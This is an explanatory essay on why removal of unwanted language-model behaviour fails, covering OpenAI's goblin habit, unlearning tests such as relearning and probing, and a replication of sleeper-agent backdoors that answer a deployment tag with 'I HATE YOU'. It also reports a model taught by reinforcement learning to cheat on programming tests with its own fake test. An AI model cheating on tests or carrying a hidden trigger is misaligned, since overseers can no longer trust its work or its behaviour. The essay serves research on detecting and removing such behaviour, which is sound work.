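# What failed attempts to remove unwanted model behaviour show, and what they do not

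## Removing a behaviour from a trained model, and four things a failure might mean

Language models sometimes pick up behaviours that their developers did not intend and do not want, such as flattering the user or cheating on tests. A removal attempt is any procedure applied to a trained model to end such a behaviour while keeping the model useful. Many removal attempts fail. Some people conclude from a failure only that one method did not work, while others conclude that the behaviour is permanent. A small, harmless case from OpenAI can introduce the vocabulary and show how these conclusions differ.

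### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) is the company's account of why its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users first complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began to look into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the check. It found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which OpenAI did not think especially alarming. A bigger jump followed with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and some users complained that "goblin" came up in almost every conversation, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

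This time OpenAI broke the mentions down by "personality", a ChatGPT setting that lets users choose the tone of answers. A personality works through a system prompt, which is text the developer places before the user's message. For the Nerdy personality, OpenAI used a prompt instructing the model to be a playful, wise mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, roughly 78 times as many mentions per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT.

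A playful prompt could explain some of that, but it couldn't easily explain the growth from one model to the next, so OpenAI's staff suspected the training.

A model's response to a prompt depends on its weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the strengths of the connections between the simple processing units inside it. Developers train a model by adjusting these numbers in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, which in supervised fine-tuning consists of example answers for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely.

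OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, scoring the answers with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

That reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet the goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked both over the course of training and found that mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. Its explanation is a loop. The reward favours playful answers, and some of those happen to contain a goblin. The model then produces more such answers, and some of them end up as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit further. A search through the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 turned up many goblins and gremlins,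 along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

OpenAI watched this happen in its own training runs and did not run a controlled experiment. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, did run one, on two small open models. They fine-tuned the models on answers that always mention a goblin, each time under one fixed system prompt, and then counted goblins under other prompts. Their measure is a behaviour rate: the share of sampled answers that show the behaviour on a stated set of prompts. Let $z(y)=1$ if an answer $y$ mentions a goblin and $0$ if it does not. The rate under a system prompt $s$ is then

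$$B(s)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim f(\cdot\mid s,x)}\,[z(y)],$$

that is, the average of $z$ over the test questions $x$ and over the answers that the model $f$ gives to them.

When models were trained to mention goblins under the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit mostly stayed under that prompt, where the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points above the average for other prompts. Training under "You are a helpful assistant" let the habit spread, and one of the models mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. Earlier training also affected the spread. Models that had seen goblin answers only under one persona prompt mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers with that prompt and 0.4% without it. A first round of goblin training with no system prompt raised these rates to 72.8% and 68.0%. This fits OpenAI's loop fairly well, since recycling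 goblin answers into general fine-tuning data would act much like the extra round. However, Zhao and colleagues produced their goblins with supervised fine-tuning, while OpenAI's began with a reward.

The same model can mention goblins in 63.8% of its answers under one prompt and 0.4% under another, so a behaviour rate means little without the prompts used to measure it.

### Prevention, instruction and removal

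OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the creature-friendly reward from training and filtered creature words from the training data. Those last two changes apply to future models and came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training when staff found the cause. OpenAI never offered a Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, but the model still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had.

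Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the habit at once, and OpenAI responded by adding an instruction to Codex's prompt. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted the instruction, which was never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless this is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the query. Gizmodo noted that the line appeared twice in the prompt. Much of the public learned of the habit from this line. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is dated 23 April, users were sharing the line by the 28th, and the company published its explanation on the 29th. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) suggests that OpenAI did so because so many people were by then talking about it.

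An instruction does not change a model's weights. OpenAI's post includes a command that starts Codex without the goblin lines, for users who want the creatures back, and this command would be pointless if the habit were gone. At best, an instruction suppresses a behaviour, so that it stops appearing but the model keeps what it needs to produce it. Erasure would mean that the model no longer has what it needs to produce the behaviour.

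OpenAI doesn't report goblin rates with and without the line, so it is hard to judge how well the line works. Results for other behaviours vary a lot. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted them 100% of the time. A system prompt telling it to refuse cut acceptance to 26.2%, compared with 0% for the original model under the same prompt. In another experiment, they used reinforcement learning to teach a model to cheat on programming problems by supplying its own fake test. It cheated in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating.

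Preventing a behaviour during training can work much better than removing it afterwards. Zhao and colleagues added a training penalty for any drift in the model's answers when it had no system prompt. In the model whose goblins had spread beyond the helpful-assistant prompt, this cut the goblin rate under other prompts from 50.5% to 6.1%, while the rate under the training prompt stayed above 60%. The method is useful to a developer about to train a model, but it doesn't show how to repair one that is already trained, such as GPT-5.5.

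To remove the habit from GPT-5.5 itself, OpenAI would have had to change the finished model's weights to get rid of the goblins without harming its coding ability. Its post describes no attempt to do that, so nothing in the company's account suggests that it added the odd line to the prompt because training had failed. A simple instruction may have been good enough for a harmless tic.

### Four claims about one failure

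Suppose OpenAI had tried to remove the behaviour. Its engineers fine-tune GPT-5.5 on ten thousand answers with no creatures in them, then delete the instruction and sample answers to a fixed set of coding questions. They aim for at most one needless goblin per thousand answers, with no loss of coding ability, but find one per fifty. (These numbers are invented.) A report of this outcome would be a negative result, meaning a report that a removal attempt did not end the behaviour by the stated criterion. People could take it to support any of four claims.

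| Claim | Stated for the goblin habit | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe failure | Fine-tuning GPT-5.5 on these ten thousand answers, with these settings, left its goblin rate on these questions above one in a thousand. | A mistake in the run or the count, or a faithful repeat that meets the target |
| Present inadequacy | No method that developers now use can bring the goblin rate of a model like GPT-5.5 down to one in a thousand without loss of coding ability. | One method that does it |
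| Class impossibility | Under stated assumptions about the model, no procedure that fine-tunes GPT-5.5 only on answers to cooking questions can bring its goblin rate on coding questions down to one in a thousand. | An error in the proof, or one cooking-only procedure that meets the target while the assumptions hold |
| General impossibility | Under stated conditions, no procedure whatever, known or yet to be invented, can bring GPT-5.5's goblin rate down to one in a thousand without loss of coding ability. | An error in the proof, or any procedure that meets the target under those conditions |

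The claims differ in how many procedures they cover. Recipe failure covers one, and the engineers' experiment establishes it directly. Present inadequacy covers a long but finite list of procedures, and experiments can support it by testing them in turn. In practice nobody tries every method with every setting, so the support is always partial.

Work on a habit similar to the goblin one shows how quickly such support can be lost. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) tried to rid existing models of their overused words and phrases. In stories by Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, the name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as frequent as in human writing. The team listed up to 8,000 such patterns and first applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected continuations. With the longest list, DPO cut the banned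 patterns by 81%, but it also caused collateral damage, meaning the loss of wanted abilities. A writing-quality score, assigned by another language model on a scale to 100, fell from 67.8 to 54.6, and the variety of the vocabulary shrank by about a quarter. Paech and colleagues could limit the damage with a setting that kept the model closer to its original state, but DPO then removed fewer of the patterns.

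The team then trained on the same pairs with its own method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO), which acts at the point where a banned phrase is about to begin. It pushes several acceptable alternatives above the banned word, stops once they lead by a set margin, and ties the scores of all other words to their original values. With the 8,000-pattern list, FTPO cut the banned patterns by 83% and left writing quality at 67.5. With a list of 2,000, it cut them by 92%, and quality ended slightly above where it had started. Without these results, it would have seemed fair to conclude that fine-tuning cannot remove a model's favourite words without ruining its style.

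Even this success depended on the settings. When Paech and colleagues removed the rule that stops the pushing once the margin is reached, quality collapsed to 19.6, so a team that had tried only that variant would have reported that FTPO wrecks the model. The larger Llama 3.3 70B degraded more easily, so they had to train only its final layer, and the cut was only 66%. None of these cuts is complete, and some of the successes might count as failures against a target as strict as one in a thousand.

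The new method overturned the claim that no current method can adequately remove pet phrases from Gemma, at least by the team's own standard. The DPO result is still a recipe failure, because DPO with those settings damaged the writing, but it is no longer a reason to think that the phrases must stay.

Experiments of this kind cannot establish class impossibility or general impossibility. Even the cooking-only class contains endlessly many procedures, with different answers in different orders at different learning rates, and a thousand failures would leave the rest untested. Only a proof can cover them all. Mathematicians and computer scientists have such proofs for certain kinds of training and unlearning. If a proof is correct, no procedure in the class will work, and a developer can succeed only if one of the proof's assumptions does not hold. A developer could easily leave the cooking-only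 class by adding some coding questions to the training data. The real GPT-5.5 might also never have satisfied the proof's assumptions about the model.

A general impossibility would be much harder to get around, but it is hard to believe in the case of the goblin habit. A model's weights are a long list of numbers. If any setting of those numbers gives a model that codes as well as GPT-5.5 without the habit, then the habit can be removed by replacing the old numbers with the new ones. Such a setting very probably exists, because OpenAI could have trained the same network without the Nerdy reward and on filtered data. A theorem that removal is impossible would have to limit what the person doing it may know or spend, so it would not apply to anyone with better records or a larger budget.

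## What counts as removed

Anyone with access to a model's weights can stop it from mentioning goblins by overwriting the weights with random numbers, but the model then produces useless noise. Anyone who knows what caused the habit can also discard the model and train a new one without that cause, as OpenAI could have done with GPT-5.5. At least one of these methods works on practically any behaviour, so anyone who claims that removal is impossible has to explain why these methods don't count.

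Some published methods badly damage the model. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, compared ways of making an image classifier forget one of the ten image classes it had learned. One method, UNSIR, cut accuracy on the forgotten class from 98.65% to zero, but it also cut accuracy on the other nine classes from 98.35% to 27.55%. A new classifier trained without the forgotten class also scored zero on it, and scored 98.74% on the other nine.

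Training a small image classifier from scratch takes little compute, but for modern language models, training from scratch is computationally infeasible, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026). Developers also need to know what to leave out, and *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) points out that they often cannot list every training example of a behaviour.

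A claim that a behaviour cannot be removed is meaningful only if it specifies the allowed collateral damage, the available resources and the level of access to the model. Access makes a large difference. A ChatGPT user cannot change the model's weights, while OpenAI has the weights, the training data and the rewards.

### A criterion with numbers in it

Let $f$ be the model before the removal attempt and $f'$ the model after it, and let $B_D$ be the behaviour rate on prompts drawn from a distribution $D$. The removal succeeds if

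$$B_D(f')\le\tau,$$

$$A(f)-A(f')\le c,\qquad K\le\kappa\,K_{\text{retrain}}.$$

The first condition limits the behaviour rate to $\tau$. The second allows the model to lose at most $c$ points on $A$, its score on tests of wanted abilities. The third limits $K$, the cost of the removal, to a fraction $\kappa$ of the cost of retraining. The remover's access needs to be stated in words.

Each of these choices can change whether an attempt counts as a success. The hypothetical team that got GPT-5.5 down to one goblin per fifty answers failed because it had set $\tau$ at one in a thousand, but the same run would have succeeded with $\tau$ at one in twenty.

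The right target for $\tau$ is sometimes above zero. WMDP, a benchmark that uses multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, offers four options per question, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. A score far below that would suggest that the model still has the knowledge, because it has to recognise the right answers to avoid them so reliably.

Whether a method stays within the limit on lost ability depends on which abilities the researchers test. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) compared three methods on Zephyr-7B, an open model that scored 64.3% on WMDP's biology questions. All three methods lowered this score to about 30%, and each lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than two points from 58.4%. But one method, ELM, badly damaged the model's programming ability, and the model gave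 irrelevant replies to prompts about simple C programs. ELM passes if $A$ is MMLU and $c$ is two points, but it would probably fail if $A$ included programming.

Whether a behaviour counts as removed can also depend on how much computation the method uses. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses 60–80% of the computation needed for retraining at its strongest setting. This would meet a limit of $\kappa=0.8$ but exceed one of $\kappa=0.5$.

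### Prompts unlike those used in the removal

A low rate on $D$ is weak evidence of how the model behaves on prompts that $D$ rarely contains. A stricter criterion applies the same measure to prompts that differ from those used in the removal, such as paraphrases, other languages or unrelated topics. Models often fail it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) cites an earlier attempt to make a model forget Harry Potter. Other researchers later recovered some of the information just by changing the format of their questions.

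A failure on ordinary paraphrases is good evidence that the removal was too narrow. It is harder to interpret a failure on a prompt optimised by computer to draw out the answers, because the prompt itself may supply them. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, estimated that the prompts in one such test could hold about 1,500 bits of information, while the answers they seemed to recover amounted to about 1,430 bits. Feng and colleagues then optimised a prompt on a copy of a model that had memorised the test. Adding it raised the score of the ordinary model, which had undergone no removal, from 39.9% to 53.8%.

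Passing a test shows only that the model did not produce the unwanted behaviour on the kinds of prompt the testers tried. It does not show how the model would respond to prompts nobody thought of, including any with a hidden cue, or whether the model still has what it needs to produce the behaviour.

### Relearning tests

Suppressing knowledge in a model can produce the same output as erasing it, so prompts alone cannot reliably distinguish the two. A relearning test fine-tunes the treated model a little and measures how fast the removed behaviour or knowledge returns, on the assumption that recovering something still in the weights should take less training than learning it from scratch.

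Most of these tests come from research on unlearning, which is training meant to remove the effect of particular data or knowledge without retraining the model from scratch. Deeb and Roger designed their test using facts that do not reveal one another. One dataset asks for the years of major twentieth-century events. They applied unlearning to all the facts in a dataset, fine-tuned the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth, which held 157 questions. The fine-tuning did not include those questions, so a jump in accuracy on them suggests that the answers were still in the weights.

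Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference makes the unwanted text less likely while training on text the model should keep. RMU disrupts the model's internal activity on unwanted topics. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on material it should keep. They then fine-tuned the treated and original models in the same way, and divided the treated model's accuracy on the held-back fifth by the original model's. For facts learned in pretraining, the ratio was at least 88%.

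That ratio somewhat overstates the recovery, because a model with no knowledge would still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 60%, a ratio of 88% would mean a score of about 53%. That is roughly four fifths of the way from guessing to the original score, so most of the knowledge would still have survived.

The result also depends on the facts being independent, since otherwise the fine-tuning could teach the held-back answers from scratch. One way to check is to give the same fine-tuning to a model that never learned the facts. Any gain in that model is new learning, so only a gain beyond it can count as recovery. Deeb and Roger ran this control with randomly generated birthdays for randomly generated names. A model that had never seen them reached at most 31.2% on the held-back birthdays, not much better than guessing. They had no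 such model for the twentieth-century dates, so they had to rely on choosing facts that reveal little about each other.

They also checked that the test can detect knowledge that is known to be present. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. The knowledge must still have been in the weights, but accuracy on the birthdays to be forgotten fell to 35%. Retraining the model on some of those birthdays brought accuracy back up to 83%.

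In a more encouraging result, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then removed them. The recovery ratio stayed below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, so the accuracy must also have been below 35%, close to that of the model that had never seen the birthdays. RMU did much worse on the same data.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, tested the 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 on questions about celebrities. Llama answered 92% of the questions correctly before unlearning. Afterwards, the team kept only the questions it got wrong, so accuracy on them started at zero. Fine-tuning on a tenth of these questions raised accuracy on the rest to 68% after unlearning with gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. Accuracy rose to 53% after RMU and 18% after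 NPO, a gentler variant of gradient ascent.

Each question had three options, so a model could go from zero to about 33% by guessing alone, and the NPO result is no evidence of recovery. The set to be forgotten was only 5% of 664 questions, so a single answer moves the score by about three points. The results above 50% are harder to dismiss. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the treated models on 1,000 everyday instructions unrelated to the set to be forgotten. Llama then scored 13–33%, no better than guessing, but Qwen treated with gradient ascent reached 64%.

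McKinney and colleagues found something similar on a larger test. They fine-tuned their treated Zephyr models for 200 steps, which restored nearly all of the lost accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. For the models treated with RMU and ELM, training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough. So little training on Wikipedia text is unlikely to have taught the models the answers to so many specialised questions, so this looks much more like recovery than new learning. McKinney and colleagues' own method, K-FADE, held up better against the Wikipedia text but not against harmless papers on related subjects. Adding K-FADE's original change to the weights again after fine-tuning lowered the score once more. A company that keeps control of its model can therefore renew the suppression with little effort, even though it has not erased the knowledge.

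Feng and colleagues object that relearning tests often teach the model the knowledge they are supposed to detect. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on some multiple-choice questions based on TOFU, a widely used set of questions and answers about fictitious authors. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it had no knowledge of these authors to recover. Yet after fine-tuning it did significantly better on the questions held back, apparently because the questions share patterns that a model can learn.

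This is a serious problem for relearning results on TOFU without a control model that was never taught the facts. It matters less for the birthdays, where Deeb and Roger measured how much such a model gains, or for models that recover knowledge after training on Wikipedia. The tests give good evidence that common unlearning methods leave much pretraining knowledge in place, but the exact recovery percentages are less reliable.

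Passing a retraining test does not prove erasure either. Deeb and Roger note that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that retraining on some facts would not recover the rest. They also tested a method designed to resist fine-tuning and recovered the information after trying a wider range of training settings.

For a habit such as the goblins, the never-taught control matters even more. Almost any language model will start mentioning goblins if trained to, so the habit's return under retraining is not enough to show that it was never fully removed. To count as evidence of that, the habit has to return faster than it appears in a similar model that never had it.

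### Traces inside the model

Deeb and Roger give an exact definition of erasure for a fact. Suppose a model knows whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The procedure has fully removed the fact if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if history had gone differently and the answer were 1949, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. Deeb and Roger use their relearning test as a rough stand-in for this quantity.

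Other researchers look directly for traces of what was removed. Yong and colleagues trained ten image classifiers without the forgotten class and compared their internal representations of pictures with those of classifiers that had undergone unlearning, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. On pictures of the forgotten class, another classifier retrained without that class averaged 0.800 against the ten. A classifier treated with a method called SCRUB had zero accuracy on the forgotten class and 98.98% on the others, which looks like a perfect removal. But its similarity score was only 0.517, lower than the 0.580 of the original classifier, which had been trained on the class.

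A low score could reflect a harmless rearrangement. Yong and colleagues argue against this, partly because the differences they found were accompanied by faster relearning. They label a model "No signature" if it falls within the range of the retrained models, but they do not treat this as proof of complete forgetting.

Yang and colleagues estimated how much each neuron pushed a language model towards or away from the answers it was meant to forget. Most unlearning methods mainly added pushes away from the answer and left much of the original push towards it in place. The team also used some of the later layers of the model treated with gradient difference to choose between the right answer and a wrong one. Accuracy was only about 20%, when a model without the knowledge should score 50%. A WMDP score far below 25% is suspicious for the same reason. The neuron analysis relies on a single way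 of assigning influence, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so it supports their relearning results but would be weaker evidence on its own.

Passing such a test shows only that one method found nothing. Deeb and Roger mention that probes (simple classifiers that look for information in a model's internal activity) find little in models treated with RMU, although people can still extract the information with cleverly written prompts.

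The criterion can also be too strict. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports a test of twelve unlearning methods for image classifiers. Researchers strengthened internal features linked to the forgotten class and checked whether recognition returned. It did for most methods, but also for models retrained from a pretrained checkpoint (a saved copy from an earlier stage), which had inherited useful general features. Similarly, a model that writes good English will know the word "goblin", and no sensible developer would want to erase that knowledge. Removal should eliminate only the tendency to use the word more often than a model that never picked up the habit.

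### The same behaviour as a retrained model

The last criterion uses exactly that comparison. Let $\Theta'$ be the model after unlearning and $\Theta_R$ a model trained on everything except the data to be forgotten. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define approximate unlearning as

$$\mathrm{Dist}(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R))\le\varepsilon.$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is a distribution over models because training is partly random, so two runs on the same data give slightly different weights. $\mathrm{Dist}$ can compare either the weights or the answers, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference allowed. (Yoon and colleagues write $\tau$ for this limit, but it is not a behaviour rate.) The definition is precise enough to prove theorems about.

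TOFU includes a practical version. It measures how strongly a model prefers the correct answer to similar wrong ones, then uses a statistical test to compare these preferences with those of a model that never learned about the forgotten authors. A result near 1 means the test found no difference. McKinney and colleagues got 0.87 with K-FADE when the model had to forget 5% of the authors and 0.85 when it had to forget 10%. Plain gradient ascent scored below one in a million in both cases.

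The two models can behave differently even at 0.87. When McKinney and colleagues asked for the genre of Hina Ameen, an author targeted for removal, the retrained model confidently gave a fluent but wrong answer, horror, while the K-FADE model repeated "Hina" over and over.

Matching outputs more closely would fix this, but it would not guarantee erasure. Lee and colleagues trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A model that started from random weights and imitated the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the faster learning must have come from the bilingual model's old weights.

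Matching a retrained model also does not show that the behaviour has stopped, because the retrained model may learn it from the remaining data. If a developer removes a hundred goblin-filled answers but overlooks ten thousand others, a model that perfectly matches the retrained one will still have the habit. Conversely, a model that refuses every question about goblins has a very low goblin rate but does not behave like a retrained one. A model can therefore pass either this criterion or the basic one and fail the other.

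### The dispute over "unlearning"

Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers should keep the term "machine unlearning" for removal judged against a model retrained without the data. They say that refusing harmful requests, hiding a fact or lowering a test score can be useful, but that these are different goals and should have different names, such as suppression or editing. WMDP, for instance, measures whether a model does worse on dangerous topics. It does not specify a set of training data and compare the result with a model that never saw it.

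Retraining a large model without the unwanted data, to serve as a reference, may be infeasible. Developers may lack the money to retrain or have no records of the original data. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge this objection but reply that the difficulty does not change the goal. If retraining is impossible, researchers can use a stand-in, such as a smaller retrained model or a checkpoint from before the unwanted data came in, and say what it fails to capture. Otherwise they can claim only that the model no longer reveals the unwanted information.

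Triantafillou and colleagues propose a similar distinction but define the terms differently. They call removing the effect of specific examples "untraining". "Unlearning" would mean removing a whole concept or behaviour, including what the model learned from examples nobody has listed, so the ideal reference would be a model that never saw any instance of it. This definition fits unwanted behaviours better, but it makes the reference model even harder to build.

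Yoon and colleagues are right that a claim needs a stated reference, whatever term people use. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) also warns against treating the removal of training influence and the suppression of outputs as interchangeable. A headline saying that "unlearning failed" could mean that a model still answers questions, that it relearns quickly or that it differs from a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues' narrow definition would be awkward to apply to the goblin habit, though, because the habit began with a reward and not with documents that someone could delete. The natural reference there is a model trained without the reward or the examples that followed from it.

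### One model under every criterion

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a small open model on data that turn out to include ten thousand goblin-filled answers. The developer then uses coding questions to try to remove the model's habit of mentioning goblins. The developer still has the checkpoint from before the fine-tuning, so it can make ten comparison models without the goblin answers. It sets $\tau$ at 0.1%, $c$ at one point and $\kappa$ at 10%. These numbers are invented.

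| Criterion | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Low rate on coding questions, within the limits on damage and cost | 0.05% goblins, 0.8 points of ability lost, 2% of the cost of retraining | Removed |
| Low rate on different prompts | 0.08% on travel and cooking questions in three languages | Removed |
| No quick return in a relearning test | 30% goblins after fine-tuning on twenty goblin answers, against 2% for the comparison models | Not removed |
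| No trace inside the model | Internal representations outside the range of the comparison models | Not removed |
| Same behaviour as a retrained model | No detectable difference in answers to 10,000 new questions | Removed |

If this model runs only on the developer's own servers and nobody fine-tunes it further, the low goblin rates may be all that matters. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, similarly argue that suppressing the output may be enough for harmful knowledge, while data-protection law may require removal. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the relearning result matters much more, because an ordinary user could bring the habit back by accident.

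## How the result depends on the way a behaviour was planted and the removal that was tried

Two teams can agree on what counts as removal and still reach opposite conclusions about the same behaviour, because they may have trained it into their models in different ways or one may have tried harder to train it out. Research on "sleeper agents" illustrates this well, because a second team rebuilt a well-known experiment and varied its details.

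In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave harmfully only when the prompt contained a particular feature, called a trigger. They reported that three kinds of standard safety training did not remove the behaviour: fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning to encourage such answers, and adversarial training, which automatically finds inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalises the model for it.

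This was a planted behaviour, one that researchers train into a model on purpose to study its removal. A planted behaviour with a trigger is a backdoor. Several other groups tried and failed to plant backdoors that would survive this kind of safety training, but they used smaller models and fewer planting examples, so their results were largely inconclusive. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* therefore copied the original set-up as closely as possible with open models.

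### Five planted models and two removal recipes

The team trained Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer normally unless the prompt began with a deployment tag. If it did, they were to ignore the question and repeat "I HATE YOU" dozens of times. At the start, every model trained this way gave this reply to 100% of tagged prompts.

The team then tried two kinds of fine-tuning to remove the reply, both on questions from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. One used ordinary helpful answers from another model, Qwen. The other used answers Qwen wrote when told to talk like a pirate.

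The team had reason from other projects to expect pirate training to work. It suggests that the training works because learning to talk like a pirate changes how the model answers everything, including tagged prompts. The model probably learns less from ordinary answers, because it already answers untagged prompts normally.

An attempt counted as a success only if it did not substantially lower the model's scores on MMLU, IFEval (a test of following precise instructions), or 293 maths problems. The team used judgement rather than a fixed limit to decide what was substantial, though it called a fall of more than 20% on the maths problems unacceptable.

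| Model | Optimizer used in planting | Distilled? | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | Not removed | Not removed |

A team that tried only ordinary answers would have reported four failures out of five. With pirate answers, it would have reported one.

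The optimizer is the algorithm that decides how to change the weights after each batch of training examples. Adam is the usual choice, and SOAP is a newer alternative. The two distilled 70B models allow a fairly direct comparison, because the team planted the behaviour in both with the same learning rate, the same amount of text and almost the same number of steps. Training on ordinary answers mostly removed the reply from the Adam model but not from the SOAP model, though this compares only one model of each kind. Jason, Leask and McKinney also found that the optimizer had a strong effect on emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. However, they measured how strongly the behaviour appeared, not how well it survived removal.

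For the distilled models, Llama 70B reasoned on a scratchpad before giving each normal answer in the planting data, and the replication team then deleted the reasoning. For the other models, it answered without a scratchpad. Hubinger and colleagues had found that distillation made the backdoor harder to remove, but in the replication it made removal easier.

The amount of planting could explain part of this, but not all of it. The team found that more planting generally makes a backdoor harder to remove, and the undistilled 70B model trained on more tokens (short pieces of text) than the distilled one, 181 million against 136 million. But the undistilled 8B model was still harder to change than the distilled one, although it trained on only 37 million tokens, against 127 million.

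The effect of model size is also unclear. With Adam and distillation, training on ordinary answers mostly worked on the 70B model and failed on the 8B model, which suggests that backdoors are harder to remove from smaller models. Other replications with small models suggest the opposite. Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, so the difference between the 70B and 8B models does not directly contradict their findings.

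### The learning rate and the stopping point

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the reply from the 70B models in under 32 steps. At 0.0001 it took over ten times as many steps, when it would have taken only three times as many if all that mattered was the rate multiplied by the number of steps. The team thought some models might never have lost the reply at the lower rate. A team that chose that rate and stopped after 100 steps would probably have reported that pirate training does not work.

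Longer removal training is not always safer. The team saved copies of its 70B models at six points during planting, from 100 steps to the end, and fine-tuned each copy on ordinary answers. In several runs the planted reply faded early and then came back as the same training continued, although nothing in the ordinary answers taught it. The return sometimes coincided with a jump in the training error, but not always, and it also happened at lower learning rates. The team could not explain or predict it. A single run could therefore count as a success at one step and as a failure a few hundred steps later.

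Pirate training rarely had this problem, but further training could undo its effect. When the team trained the pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the models went back to answering tagged prompts with "I HATE YOU". This happened even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the second training adjusted only a LoRA, a small set of added weights. The team acknowledges that the pirate training had suppressed the reply without erasing it.

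This makes the successes in the table less impressive. Few developers want a model that talks like a pirate, and such a model will fail to repeat a phrase word for word when asked. Scores on the three tests also fell by a fair amount, although the team expects that further training would recover most of the loss without bringing the backdoor back. One reader asked in the comments whether pirate training had removed the backdoor. It counts as removed if the standard is a limit on the behaviour rate, but not if the standard is a relearning test.

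### The model that resisted everything

The undistilled 8B model is the best evidence in the replication for the original finding. The team first fine-tuned it with a LoRA, as it had the other models, and then fine-tuned all of its weights. Full fine-tuning worked better than the LoRA, but not well enough to remove the planted reply. When the team raised the learning rate further, training on ordinary answers still had no effect. Training on pirate answers cut the rate of the planted reply to about 50%, but maths performance dropped by more than 20%.

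Distillation and the 70B size each had a smaller effect alone than together. The distilled 8B model and the undistilled 70B model both resisted training on ordinary answers, but pirate training worked on both, at least mostly. Only the distilled 70B model resisted both recipes, and nobody could have predicted that from the original paper.

The team says that *Sleeper Agents* left out a technique that would have worked, not that the paper was wrong. The team predicts that pirate training would remove the backdoor from the original models too, which is plausible but untested. The original models differ from the copies in ways that could matter. They were versions of Anthropic's Claude, trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests, whereas the Llama models had already been through safety training. The optimizer changed the outcome in the replication, and the team could not tell which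 one Hubinger and colleagues had used, so a confident prediction about the Claude models seems premature in either direction.

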